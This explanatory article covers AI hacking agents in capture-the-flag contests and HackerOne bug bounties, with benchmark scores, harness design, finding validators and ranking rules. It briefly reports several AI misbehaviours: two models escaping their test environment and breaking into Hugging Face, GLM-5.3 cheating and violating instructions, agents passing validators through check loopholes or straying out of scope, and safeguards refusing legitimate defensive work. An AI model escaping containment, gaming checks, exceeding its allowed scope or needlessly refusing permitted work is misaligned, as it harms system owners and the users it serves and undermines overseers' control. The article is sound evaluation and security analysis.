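# AI agents in live bug-bounty programmes and human hacking contests

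## Hacking contests, bug bounties and fixed test suites

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it run a command on a computer, read the output and choose the next command. Agents can look for security flaws, and how well they do it matters to both defenders and attackers of computer systems. Researchers first measured this with fixed sets of test tasks. Since 2025, AI developers, security companies and research groups have also entered agents in two settings long used by people: capture-the-flag contests, where teams race to solve security puzzles, and bug-bounty programmes, where organisations pay outsiders who report flaws in real systems.

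### Capture-the-flag contests

In a capture-the-flag (CTF) security contest, a team proves that it has solved a challenge by submitting a hidden string, called the flag. In an invented beginner's challenge, the organisers put up a small website where people keep private notes, and they hide the string `flag{a_number_is_not_a_lock}` in the administrator's note. A player opens an account, writes a note and sees that its web address ends in 57. She changes the 57 to a 1, and the site shows her the administrator's note, because the programmer forgot to make it check who was asking. She pastes the string into the scoring page, which compares it with the right answer and gives her team the points, so nobody has to judge her method.

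Most capture-the-flag contests (CTFs) are jeopardy-style, meaning the organisers post a board of separate, unchanging challenges in categories such as cryptography, web security and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Harder challenges earn more points. At the contest of BSides San Francisco, a security conference, the hardest challenges earn up to ten times as many points as the easiest, and speed breaks ties, according to *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) by Include Security, a security-testing firm whose staff took part.

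In an attack-defence CTF, each team attacks its rivals' services while repairing its own. Each team would run its own copy of the notes website, containing its own flag, and would have to fix the missing check before a rival exploited it. CyberArena, a research project that sets AI agents against each other in pairs, uses rules typical of the format. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 described them in *网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始* (2026). A match has three rounds of 20 minutes. The platform plants new flags each round, but repairs carry over, so an attack that worked once may fail the next time. A separate program keeps checking that each service still works, because a team could otherwise protect its flag by switching the service off. Captured flags, defended flags and working services count equally towards the score.

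Some contests test only defence. In the US Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (CCDC), student teams protect a network while attackers working for the organisers try to break in.

### Bug-bounty programmes

A bug-bounty programme is an organisation's standing offer to pay outsiders for flaws they report in named systems. A public page sets the scope, meaning which systems outsiders may test and which methods they may use. A company might open its main website and mobile app to testing, exclude a site that a partner runs, and forbid anything that could slow the service down for customers.

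An outsider who finds a flaw writes a report that explains where it is, how to reproduce it and what harm it could do. Staff of the organisation, or of a platform that works for it, then triage the report by checking whether it is real, new and within scope. They reject it if they cannot reproduce the flaw or if somebody else reported it earlier. If it passes, the organisation grades the flaw's severity, pays accordingly and repairs the system. A vulnerability disclosure programme (VDP) works similarly but normally pays nothing. Platforms such as HackerOne host programmes for many organisations and rank the people who report to them. The security companies XBOW and Tenzai have placed their agents in these rankings.

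In the CTF, capturing the flag is enough to confirm the flaw in the notes website. On a real site, the same behaviour might be a serious leak, or it might be harmless because the owner meant those pages to be public. According to Include Security, mistaking intentionally public pages for a leak is a common false alarm in penetration testing, the security testing that companies commission from professionals. The firm also points out that a CTF player who breaks the rules risks little more than disqualification, whereas a tester who goes outside the agreed scope can do serious damage.

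### Static suites, and what can go wrong with them

A static suite is a fixed, reusable set of test tasks with known answers. Three such suites dominate the reporting of AI hacking skills. Cybench consists of 40 professional-level CTF tasks from four past competitions. NYU CTF Bench has about 200 challenges, according to *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, a post by the security company depthfirst. The largest, CyberGym, contains 1,507 past flaws from 188 software projects, according to the paper of the same name. In its standard setting, "Level 1", the agent receives a description of an old flaw and the program's source code, and must write an input that triggers the flaw.

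The main advantage of a static suite is that evaluators can give the same tasks to last year's model and this year's and compare the results. But a suite can become less useful as it is reused, for two reasons. One is contamination, which happens when a model has seen the tasks or their solutions, either in training or by searching during the test. Suites that draw on past contests run a high risk of this because CTF players usually publish their solutions. The other is saturation, which happens when models solve nearly all of the tasks, so evaluators can no longer use the suite to tell them apart.

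Scores depend on the harness as well as the model. The harness is the software that makes a model an agent by giving it tools, memory and instructions. In the original Cybench tests, as Yan explains in *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*, the harness ran a simple loop in which the agent issued a command, saw the output and updated its memory. The memory held the starting instructions and only the last three exchanges, and the agent had to stop after 15 steps. Elicitation is the work of getting a model's best performance on a task through tools, prompts and harness design.

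### Where the suites stand in late 2026

The strongest systems now have similar scores near the top of Cybench. *CT0* (2026), a paper about a small language model for security work, reports that the best scores rose from under 20% to above 80% of whole challenges over two years. Those runs covered 33 of the 40 challenges and allowed three attempts at each, with up to 300 interactions per attempt. The specialised model alias3 solved 28 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 27. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported higher figures in April 2026. *Section 3*, an outside summary of its system card (the safety document that accompanies a new model), lists both Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview at 100% on a subset of 35 challenges.

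The same tasks look much harder on a smaller budget. Cybench also splits its 40 challenges into 171 guided subtasks, and the strongest reference model in *CT0* solved 56.1% of these with one attempt at each and a small allowance of steps. Whether a suite is saturated therefore depends on its rules as well as its tasks, and a Cybench score means little unless the developer also states the number of attempts and the budget.

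CyberGym scores approached the maximum faster. The best combinations of model and harness scored about 20% when the benchmark appeared in June 2025. In April 2026, depthfirst reported 83.1% for Claude Mythos Preview and mentioned later company claims above 90%. An August survey, *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), lists 83.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The newest figure is from November, when Ding and Wu (2026) obtained 85.3% with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*. These models from three developers scored within about two points of each other using different harnesses, so their ranking is not informative.

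Part of what remains is scoring noise. CyberGym accepts an input if it crashes the old version of a program but not the repaired version. Ding and Wu checked whether the accepted inputs had triggered the intended flaw. In one task, on the text-rendering library HarfBuzz, GLM-5.3 crashed a different part of the program and passed because the repaired version happened to fix that part too. Counting only confirmed hits on the intended flaw lowered the score from 85.3% to 78.8%. Ding and Wu also found inconsistent materials in 338 tasks. In 205 of these, the "repaired" version still contained a flaw that fitted the description, so CyberGym could reject a correct answer. A language model did much of this checking, and Ding and Wu want its verdicts on the inputs independently validated. Even so, a gap of two or three points near the top of CyberGym is smaller than the uncertainty in its scoring.

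It is less clear whether NYU CTF Bench is saturated. 机器之心 wrote in November that reported scores on all three suites often exceed 80%, but Stanford AIMS's *NYU CTF Bench*, a catalogue page that draws on 15 leaderboard submissions, marks the suite as not saturated. Both can be true if the strongest models never entered the leaderboard, but a general remark in a news article is not enough evidence to call the suite saturated.

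Some practitioners had given up on public test suites earlier. In July, Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quoted David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, who said his firm's agents had passed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks and the firm had judged such tests "useless" by the end of 2025. Slater sells a competing kind of test, but published scores support his claim that agents have saturated the public ones.

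### Why one low score proves little

A high score can mislead because of contamination, and a low one because testers did not try hard enough to get the model to perform well. The standard example of a misleadingly low score is InterCode-CTF, which is now dated: the suite is from 2023 and the models tested are from 2023 and 2024. *InterCode* (2023) describes 100 tasks from picoCTF, a practice site for high-school students, each consisting of instructions, files and a hidden flag. OpenAI's GPT-4 solved 40 of them in the first published test. Google DeepMind later reported that its Gemini 1.0 model solved 24 of 81, and read the result as a sign of weak hacking ability.

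Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, then spent some weeks on the harness alone. They worked at Palisade Research, which studies the hacking abilities of AI systems. They removed 15 tasks that their agents could not solve, for reasons such as missing web pages, and gave GPT-4o the remaining 85 in the old harness, which allowed ten commands and cut each output to 500 characters. It solved 26 with one attempt at each task and 43 with ten. They then let it see its full history, installed the tools it kept trying to use, had it write out its reasoning before each command, and raised the limit to 30 turns. With these changes, GPT-4o solved 79 tasks with up to five attempts at each. Using a stronger model for the planning step raised the total to 81.

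Accounts of this case often simplify it. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes a rise from 40% to 92% in five weeks and attributes both figures to GPT-4o. The 40% was GPT-4's score on the full set of 100 tasks. In a fair comparison, on the same 85 tasks, the same model solved 43 in the old harness and 79 in the new one, with fewer attempts.

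Training-data contamination complicates the result but doesn't overturn it. An earlier agent had sometimes submitted flags from unrelated tasks, so Turtayev and colleagues asked an agent to submit flags without solving anything. It got nine right, though seven of those tasks looked easy enough to answer immediately. They concluded that the training data probably included part of the suite. But both harnesses used GPT-4o, so memorisation alone can hardly explain the 36 extra solutions.

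A low score is therefore only a lower bound on a model's ability, reached by one team with one harness and one budget. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* provides newer but less clear evidence of this. Participants who used the leading models of August 2025 as chatbots, with eight hours to work, found the harder CTF challenges very difficult, but the paper reports that people without expertise can now solve all of them with agents. Better models account for some of that change, and nobody has separated their share from the harness's. Palisade responded to the risk of underestimating models by inviting outside teams, each with its own harness, to compete in live contests.

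### Three properties of a live test

A live test can differ from a fixed test suite in up to three ways. Its tasks may be new, so the model cannot have seen them in training. Its targets may change during the test because an opponent repairs them or an owner updates them. And people with no stake in the agent may decide whether it succeeded.

| Format | New tasks | Targets that change during the test | Outside judges |
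|---|---|---|---|
| Static suite | No | No | Rarely; developers often run it themselves |
| Jeopardy-style CTF | Yes | No | Yes, through an automatic flag check |
| Attack-defence CTF | Yes | Yes, as rivals make repairs | Yes, through flags and service checks |
| Bug-bounty programme | Yes, since only unreported flaws count | Sometimes, when the owner updates the system | Yes, through triage |

New challenges are not necessarily original. Include Security warn that easier CTF challenges are likely to be minor variations on puzzles with published solutions. CyberArena has changing targets, but 14 of its 40 tasks come from past contests and the other 26 from publicly known flaws. The changing targets still matter. 机器之心 report that on 30 tasks GPT-5.6 Sol had solved in full when nobody was defending them, the model's success rate fell to 52% by the third round against opponents who made repairs.

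Contests and bounty programmes also differ in how outsiders judge the results. Checking a flag needs no discretion, while a triage team has to weigh harm, novelty and the owner's intentions, and two teams may weigh them differently. All three properties make these tests hard to repeat. The organisers at BSides San Francisco publish source code and solutions after each event, which helps learners but means those challenges can no longer serve as a clean test. A model entered the following year will face different puzzles and rivals.

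### The main entries, 2025 to 2026

Entries also differ in how much people did. An autonomous agent works without a person choosing its steps or correcting it during the task, while in an AI-augmented team people direct, check or work beside AI agents. The Claude results below come from Anthropic, whose staff entered the model in seven competitions during 2025. Petrov and Volkov reported the two events hosted by Hack The Box, a commercial hacking-practice platform. One line covers the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest between AI systems only, run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Its result comes from Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA's $4M Cybersecurity Showdown*.

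| Date | Event | AI entry | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 February 2025 | CCDC Western qualifier (defence) | Claude | 10th of 28 teams |
| 7–17 March 2025 | PicoCTF (jeopardy-style, for schools) | Claude | 297th of 10,460; 32 of 41 challenges |
| 14–16 March 2025 | AI vs. Humans, Hack The Box | Seven agents | Best agent 20th of 403 registered teams |
| 21–26 March 2025 | Cyber Apocalypse, Hack The Box | Four agents | Best agent 859th of 8,129 registered teams |
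| 28 March 2025 | CCDC Western regional (defence) | Claude | 6th of 9 teams |
| 4 April 2025 | PlaidCTF (expert level) | Claude | No challenge solved |
| 12–14 April 2025 | DEF CON CTF qualifier (expert level) | Claude | No challenge solved |
| 24–26 June 2025 | Airbnb's contest for technology companies | Claude | 39th of about 180; 15 of 30 challenges |
| August 2025 | DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, final | Seven AI systems | 54 of 70 planted flaws found |
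| 2025–2026 | HackerOne (bug bounties) | Agents from XBOW and Tenzai | Places in rankings built for human reporters |
| 2026 | BSides San Francisco CTF | AI-augmented and automated teams | 16 teams solved every challenge |

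## How an agent works through a bug-bounty programme

*XBOW on HackerOne* (Waisman, 2025) is the security company XBOW's detailed account of its work on HackerOne, where its website-testing agent had reached the top of the rankings. Before entering bug-bounty programmes, the company tried the agent on existing CTF challenges, 104 realistic scenarios it had created and open-source web applications. The agent could read the source code of the open-source applications, but on HackerOne it saw only what an outside visitor sees.

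XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* describes the work from reading a programme's rules to filing a report. XBOW calls the agent "fully autonomous" and writes that it needs no human input, but the article also describes company staff taking part at several stages.

### Reading the rules

A bug-bounty test is lawful because the system's owner has permitted it. In most countries it is a crime to enter a computer system without permission, whatever the intruder's motive, and owners can give permission only for their own systems. Owners also restrict testing methods because customers keep using the sites during the tests. FireCompass (2026), a security company that ran an agent on HackerOne from April to July 2026, warns that a model without outside controls may follow a promising lead out of scope or send so many requests that a site stops working. In July 2026, two OpenAI models under evaluation escaped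 their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026).

An agent's operator starts with the programme's policy page and must turn it into a list of web domains that the agent may test. Programme owners write these pages for people, in no standard form. XBOW used language models to extract the rules, and staff curated the results by hand. Software then added subdomains to the list, which are separate sites under a main address, such as shop.example.com under example.com.

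This stage went wrong at least once, when a programme that banned "automatic scanners" removed XBOW. The ban concerned the method of testing, so a perfect list of domains would not have prevented the removal. XBOW mentions it only in a parenthesis and does not explain whether the software missed the ban or somebody misjudged what it covered. Programmes also marked some of XBOW's reports as merely informative. The company notes that many of these came from programmes that excluded flaws in third-party software or ruled out whole classes of flaw.

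FireCompass routed every action its models took against a target through rule-based software. The software blocks hosts outside the scope, caps the number of requests to each host and by default refuses anything that would write or delete data. Staff can halt all running agents with one signal. The limits apply even if a model loses or misinterprets its instructions, but the software can enforce only limits that a programmer can express exactly, like a host name or a request rate. If a programme bans automatic scanners, a person has to decide whether the agent counts as one. Shinobi (2026), another company with an agent on HackerOne, configured each programme's domains, restrictions and other rules before testing began.

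### Choosing and grouping targets

HackerOne hosts hundreds of thousands of potential targets. XBOW could scan thousands of websites at once, but it was a start-up with a limited budget, so it built software to rank the targets. The software scored each site on the list of permitted domains, using signs such as login forms, the number of reachable pages and interfaces, the underlying technology and the presence of a protective filter. XBOW published neither the weights nor any test of whether high-scoring sites contained more flaws. A low score could steer the agent away from a vulnerable site without anyone noticing. Because the agent's findings come from sites that XBOW expected to be worth scanning, they don't show how often it would succeed on a typical website.

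Large programmes often contain many copies of one site, such as the test versions that developers use before a release. A flaw in one copy probably exists in the others, so testing them all wastes money. XBOW grouped the copies in two ways. It compared their content with SimHash, which reduces a page to a short string of bits called a fingerprint. In its usual form, SimHash converts each phrase on the page into its own string of bits, then sets each bit of the fingerprint to the value that is more common at that position. Pages that share most of their phrases get fingerprints that differ in only a few positions. XBOW also took a screenshot of each site with a headless browser, a web browser that a program controls without displaying anything on a screen, and compared fingerprints of the screenshots.

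Both comparisons measure how alike two sites are on the surface. Two copies can look identical while one runs an older, vulnerable version of the software, and an agent that tests only the newer copy will miss the flaw.

FireCompass's software instead gave priority to systems that a programme had just added to its scope, since other researchers were less likely to have reported their flaws already. That is a sensible way to win credit on a platform that rewards whoever reports a flaw first, though how recently a system was added has little to do with how weak it is.

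### Searching for flaws

In the next stage the agent examines a site and produces candidate flaws, each with some evidence. XBOW published little about how its agent searches. FireCompass described its system as several agents with separate jobs. Some map the site's pages and interfaces, others test possible flaws, and an orchestrating program decides the order of work and looks for ways to combine findings. A router sends each task to whichever model currently does it best. Large general models plan long sequences of steps, while small models that FireCompass trained for narrow security tasks make the frequent, routine decisions at lower cost. Shinobi's agent first describes what the application is for, how data moves through it and who should be able to see what, then plans its tests from that description.

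The search often fails for a mundane reason, such as the agent being logged out. PentesterLab (2026), a training company for web security, discusses a bug-hunting bot that reached the flaws responsible for much of the real impact only after its developer found a way to keep it logged in. Many of these were access-control flaws like the one in the notes website. PentesterLab concludes that most of the work is in the system around the model, which agrees with what Palisade's researchers found when they changed only the harness on InterCode-CTF.

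XBOW's staff also narrowed the search in advance by focusing on particular classes of flaw. The agent was best suited to classes in which a program could confirm its findings. The company needed this confirmation because its agent, like others, reported many flaws that did not exist.

### Why language models report flaws that do not exist

Some false reports come from ordinary mistakes, which agents can make even when they are able to run commands and test their own suspicions. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a New York University professor who builds XBOW's agents, gave an example in his 2025 talk at the Black Hat security conference, *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*. An agent put quotation marks in the wrong place in a command, so the command read the password file on the agent's own machine. The agent then presented the contents as proof of a flaw in the target.

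The larger part of his explanation is statistical and would hold even for a careful model. Suppose a disease affects one person in 10,000, and a test gives the right answer 99% of the time for both the sick and the healthy. Bayes' theorem gives the chance that a person who tests positive is ill:

P(ill | positive) = P(positive | ill) × P(ill) / P(positive)

= (0.99 × 0.0001) / (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0098

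About 1% of the people who test positive are sick, because healthy people are so numerous that even a small error rate among them produces far more positives than the few sick people do. Flaws in web pages are also rare. If an agent judged 10,000 pages with 99% accuracy and one page had a flaw, it would report about 100 sound pages along with the flawed one. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows how common flaws are on live websites or how often a given model misjudges a page.

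Repeated attempts make false alarms more likely. In a separate project on open-source software, XBOW attacked each application 100 times for each of several kinds of flaw. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 100 attempts at one kind of flaw would produce at least one false alarm in 63% of applications without that flaw. An agent can benefit from many attempts only if the check on its findings almost never accepts a false one.

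### How a program checks a finding

Dolan-Gavitt reported that simply asking a model whether a finding is real gives a very high rate of false positives, and NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* quotes his advice "not to trust language models when they tell you there's a vulnerability". Using a second model for the check leaves the same base-rate problem. The second model also usually reads the first model's write-up, so it may accept a confident description of something that never happened. If the two models learned from similar data, they are likely to miss the same errors.

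XBOW instead had the agent submit evidence, which an ordinary program then tested. The program, which XBOW calls a validator, ignores the agent's argument and checks only whether a particular effect occurs. Dolan-Gavitt thought the advice might become outdated, and pointed out that Google's and OpenAI's models had achieved gold-medal scores at the mathematical olympiad by checking their own work. XBOW also writes in *The Road to Top 1* that a language model sometimes took part in validation, so its practice was less strict than the talk suggests.

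The most reliable evidence of a successful attack is the kind that CTFs use. The tester plants a long random string somewhere an outsider should not be able to reach. If the agent returns the string, it must have got there, because guessing the string is practically impossible. XBOW used this method on open-source applications that it ran on its own machines. It has no right to put a file on the server of a stranger's live website, so bug-bounty work needs checks that do not depend on the owner's help.

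XBOW uses a program to check its agent's claims of cross-site scripting, a website flaw that lets an outsider run code in another visitor's browser and act in that visitor's name. The agent must supply a web address and, if the flaw appears only after logging in, a saved browser session. The program opens the address in a headless browser, waits for a pop-up window containing an agreed message, and confirms that the pop-up came from the target's site. It checks only what happens in the browser, so the agent can find the address by any route.

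A passed test shows that outside code ran on the target's site, in the browser used, at that moment. It does not show whether the site's owner would care, whether the page is in scope or whether another researcher has already reported the flaw. A failed test is weaker evidence, because the flaw may appear only in a different browser or after a visitor clicks on something.

Dolan-Gavitt described three occasions on which an agent passed the cross-site scripting check without finding a flaw. In the first, the checking program did not verify that the agent had supplied an ordinary web address, and the agent supplied one that produced the pop-up without involving any website. In the second, the developers had disabled a browser rule that keeps different sites apart, and the agent used this to alter the browser's history. In the third, the program accepted a number in the browser's log as evidence,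 which proved too weak a sign. CyberGym's automatic scoring has a similar weakness, as the HarfBuzz case showed.

Stricter checks can reject real flaws. For a flaw that lets outsiders read files on a server, XBOW could ask the agent for one request that returns a well-known system file, but Dolan-Gavitt noted that this lets through more false findings. XBOW could instead demand a small program that fetches any file by name, which is far harder to fake but rejects more real flaws. Among the checks available without the owner's help, he rated those for cross-site scripting, for sites that forward visitors to an outsider's address, and for one kind of tampering with stored pages as suitable for bug bounties. Those for reading files, running commands and querying databases relied on rules of thumb and had somewhat more false positives. Some of XBOW's checks therefore came closer than others to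 the aim in the title of his talk, "Zero false positives".

The checks also run against live systems, so they need limits too. The check for stored pages has to trigger an error and see whether the site saves the error page and serves it again. XBOW's program adds a random value to each of its requests so that real visitors do not receive the broken page.

### What the program cannot decide

Retrieving a planted string or triggering a pop-up window shows that an agent can do something on a system, but not that the owner wanted to prevent it. Dolan-Gavitt gives the example of software on home storage devices, much of which deliberately lets its user read every file on the machine. An agent that reads a file through such software is using an intended feature.

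Access-control flaws often raise this difficulty. On the notes website, a program could easily confirm that one account can open another's note, but not that the owner meant the notes to be private, because that may not be written down anywhere. XBOW partly solved this by having a person plant strings in places that should be secret, such as another user's private profile field. The program can then check the result, but a person must first decide what should be secret. Dolan-Gavitt listed access control and business logic (errors in the rules of an application, such as a discount that a customer can claim twice) as inherently hard to validate automatically. Access-control flaws are also fairly common. Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home*, a comparison of AI models by a company that makes code-analysis tools, places the most common kind fourth among the types that HackerOne lists.

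An agent's findings thus depend partly on what its company can check. *Be skeptical of milestone announcements by young AI startups*, a critical essay, relays a claim from a post on X by the essayist's friend that cross-site scripting earned about 90% of XBOW's ranking score. The claim is hard to verify because most of XBOW's reports are not public. XBOW's own list of findings includes many other classes of flaw but doesn't give the share of each. Dolan-Gavitt did publish shares for the open-source project, where one form of cross-site scripting made up 46% of the reported flaws.

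By 2026 the mix of findings had changed for at least some companies. Of the 161 findings that Shinobi broke down by class, 62 were access-control flaws of the notes-website kind and only six were cross-site scripting. Shinobi attributes this to its agent studying each application before testing it. After its platform validated every finding automatically, staff verified each one by hand, so the change does not show that software can now judge an owner's intentions.

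### Human review and the word "autonomous"

XBOW's security team reviewed every finding before submission, which the company attributes to HackerOne's policy on automated tools. FireCompass cites a HackerOne requirement that people validate AI-assisted findings before anyone files them. If HackerOne applies its rules this way, a company cannot have an agent do everything from reading a programme's policy to filing a report without human approval, however good the agent is. Human experts also support autonomous agents in HackerOne's own testing service, and HackerOne puts the accuracy of the agents' findings at about 88%.

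Review takes time as well as money. FireCompass paid for one review shift a day, and genuine findings waited in the queue while competitors reported the same flaws. The company concluded that it should add reviewers before improving its agent. XBOW had a similar backlog in its open-source project, with 174 flaws reported and about 650 more issues waiting. Dolan-Gavitt said that finding the maintainers and sending them reports was the hardest part to automate.

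| Task | XBOW, 2025 | FireCompass, 2026 | Shinobi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn programme rules into limits | Language models, then staff | Software imports the scope; fixed rules enforce it | Platform configured for each programme before testing |
| Decide which flaws to pursue | Staff chose classes of flaw | Agents try a standard range of web flaws | Agent plans tests; staff mainly file serious flaws |
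| Test the evidence | Programs, sometimes with a language model | Validation agents, which must produce a working proof | The platform's automatic check |
| Approve each report | Staff | Staff | Staff, who also adapt the text |

XBOW's phrase "fully autonomous" is reasonable for the search of a single website, since nothing in the company's account suggests that a person chose the agent's steps or corrected it once it had started. It is wrong for the whole operation, because people interpreted rules, selected classes of flaw and reviewed findings before they went to the owner. The review matters most to an evaluator, because XBOW filed nearly 1,060 reports but did not publish how many findings its team had rejected. Without that number, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the reports' quality came from the validators and how much from the reviewers.

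Waisman writes that XBOW released each new capability on HackerOne as soon as it was ready and used the responses to reduce false positives. The company also collected records of the agent's work to train its models further. Triage staff at the programmes were in effect correcting the system between runs. XBOW's HackerOne results for the quarter therefore come from a changing system. A developer who runs a static test suite can freeze the model and harness first, but XBOW had no reason to do so, since it wanted a better product.

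### Tenzai and the choice of an open-weight model

Tenzai, an Israeli company founded in 2025, entered HackerOne's rankings a year after XBOW and finished first in the third quarter of 2026. Metz reports in *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI* that Tenzai took part for three months using models from the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. SBS, a South Korean broadcaster, identifies the model as GLM-5.2, citing Tenzai.

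Tenzai seems to have published nothing about this run comparable to XBOW's account. On its home page, *AI-Powered Penetration Testing*, the company says its agents carry out whole security tests in a purpose-built harness, finding flaws, combining them and producing repeatable proofs. Customers can set the scope, direct the agent, narrow its work and review its reasoning at every step. The page does not cover how much Tenzai's staff steered the agent on HackerOne, how many findings they discarded or what the run cost. Tenzai calls the agent autonomous in a press release on its CTF results, but those come from practice platforms that check flags automatically, so no reviewer has to approve an answer.

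The reason for choosing GLM-5.2 is also inferred. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that users can modify such a model, adapt it to a narrow task, remove its safety controls and run it without depending on a commercial provider. Closed models can refuse legitimate security work. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that safeguards on American models obstructed the company's defenders as they tried to contain the July break-in, so it turned to a Chinese model. An agent that tests websites all day would meet the same refusals.

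CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI systems, concluded that, at its release, GLM-5.2 was probably better at cyber tasks than every other open-weight model. Semgrep found that it beat Claude at detecting access-control flaws in open-source applications. However, the models in that comparison ran in different harnesses and could read source code, which a bug-bounty agent normally cannot.

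Low cost is a less certain explanation. The nearest published figure for a comparable run is FireCompass's budget of about $5,000 a month, which covered cloud services and AI computing but not the reviewers' wages. The best evidence on the cost of the models themselves is a November test by the Israeli firm A Security, described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. The firm ran seven models in turn in the same four-agent system, testing each on newly built web applications with planted flaws. GLM-5.3, the successor to Tenzai's model, cost $10.49 per confirmed finding. The closed models ranged from $9.54 for Gemini 3.8 Flash to $31.85 for GPT-5.6 Sol, while another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, cost $0.81. Open-weight models are therefore not always cheaper, and these figures omit the cost of discovering leads, operating browsers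 and writing reports.

The same test gives a rough measure of how well models keep to an assignment. DeepSeek's model reported findings outside its assigned lead on at least 4.5% of leads, against less than 2.5% for the others. An attacker can ignore this, but in a bug-bounty programme it could lead the agent into a system that the owner never opened to testing. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models for security risks, recorded GLM-5.3 violating instructions as well as carrying out successful multistage attacks. Neither test covered GLM-5.2 inside Tenzai's harness, which may well have stricter controls. But a company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines cannot count on a provider to stop a request that goes too far, so it has to build the limits into its own software.

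## What a bug-bounty ranking measures

XBOW's and Tenzai's agents both finished first in HackerOne rankings, XBOW's a year before Tenzai's. Waisman concluded from XBOW's result that an AI can "perform at the highest level of security research". HackerOne ranks accounts by reputation, a points total that rises or falls as programmes judge an account's reports. Whether first place supports Waisman's conclusion depends on what earns points and which accounts a ranking includes.

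### How a report earns or loses points

A new HackerOne account starts with 100 points, and its total cannot fall below zero. The platform's documentation pages *Reputation* and *Report States* give the point values and define the outcomes.

| Outcome | Meaning | Points |
|---|---|---|
| New or pending | Nobody has reached a final decision | 0 |
| Triaged | The receiving side has confirmed the flaw and passed it on for repair | +7 |
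| Resolved | The programme has repaired the flaw | Keeps the +7 |
| Informative | The information is valid but requires no action, often because the system is out of scope or the owner accepts the risk | 0 |
| Duplicate | Somebody reported the flaw earlier, or the owner already knew of it | +2, 0 or −5 |
| Not applicable | The report contains no valid, reproducible issue | −5, or 0 if the reporter withdraws it |
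| Spam | The report describes no real flaw, or is abusive or an advertisement | −10 |

A duplicate report earns two points if the earlier report led to a repair, and none if the repair had already happened. The hacker loses five points if the earlier report was already public or the programme had rejected that report as not applicable.

A bounty adds more points, depending on how it compares with the programme's usual payments. HackerOne uses the programme's mean bounty and its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the payments spread around the mean. A bounty at least one standard deviation above the mean earns 50 points, any other bounty above the mean earns 25, one up to a standard deviation below it earns 15, and a smaller one earns 10. If a programme's mean bounty is $500 and its standard deviation is $300, a $900 bounty earns 50 points, $600 earns 25, $300 earns 15 and $100 earns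 10. With the seven points for triage, a paid flaw earns between 17 and 57 points, while a flaw in an unpaid programme earns seven.

A small firm's largest bounty can bring as much reputation as a bank's, even if the bank pays fifty times more. Eight confirmed reports to unpaid programmes earn 56 points, nearly as many as one outstanding paid finding.

HackerOne has made one change that favours unpaid work. According to its *Introducing Reputation*, the platform originally gave the seven points only when a programme closed a report as resolved. It now gives them at triage and takes them back if the programme later closes the report in another way. A reporter can therefore earn points from a programme that confirms flaws but repairs them slowly or never.

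Accounts with more reputation also get more chances to earn it. Those with a high total can be invited to private programmes, which fewer people test, and HackerOne limits how many reports an account may submit when its total drops. Shinobi began on public programmes and received private invitations as it accumulated results.

### Signal and impact

Because reputation is a total, an account can raise it by filing more reports of the same quality. HackerOne acknowledged in *Expanding Reputation* that the total sometimes made it hard to see quality because of quantity, and added two averages to correct this. Signal is the average number of points per report, from −10 to 7, and Impact is the average number of points per bounty, from 0 to 50.

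HackerOne's *Signal & Impact* gives the example of two imaginary researchers, Alice and Bob, who both have 141 points. Alice's signal is 4.6 and Bob's is 2.09, so programmes have found her reports valid more consistently. Her impact is also higher, at 15.83 against 9.5, which means her bounties tended to be larger by the standards of the programmes that paid them.

Signal leaves out duplicates, reports marked informative and reports that the researcher withdrew. A high signal therefore shows that programmes rejected few reports outright. An account can have one even if many of its reports gave the owner nothing new or nothing worth acting on. Impact leaves out unpaid programmes.

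### One platform, many rankings

The main board orders accounts by reputation, but HackerOne's *Leaderboards* describes many others. Viewers can restrict a board to paid programmes or to VDPs, and can choose a quarter, a year or the platform's whole history. They can also rank accounts by serious flaws alone, by one category of flaw, by one type of system or within one country. The country boards include only researchers who name their country in their profile. The "Up and Comers" board covers accounts that submitted their first valid report within the last 90 days.

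The flaw-category board alone offers eight categories, three views by programme type and two by account type, which makes 48 rankings for a single quarter. A company with many reports has many chances to find a ranking that it leads.

In an article, FireCompass listed top-three positions that it held on 17 July 2026, all under a filter for US businesses testing web applications. Its first place among newcomers was therefore only among US companies that had filed their first valid report within the previous 90 days. Its second place for serious flaws, "ahead of XBOW", was for a quarter that was 17 days old, and XBOW had announced a year earlier that it was no longer trying to climb the rankings. The article nonetheless claims a place in "the world's top three". FireCompass did publish the date and the filter, and a press release by FireCompass (2026) adds that HackerOne had not verified its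 claims.

On 5 August 2025, after XBOW's rise, HackerOne changed its rankings to distinguish individual researchers from what it called AI-powered collectives. It had admitted the first AI agents that February, under special rules. Five months later, its co-founder Michiel Prins wrote in *What We've Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity* that researchers had asked for the leaderboard to change and that the company was working on separate rankings for individuals and companies.

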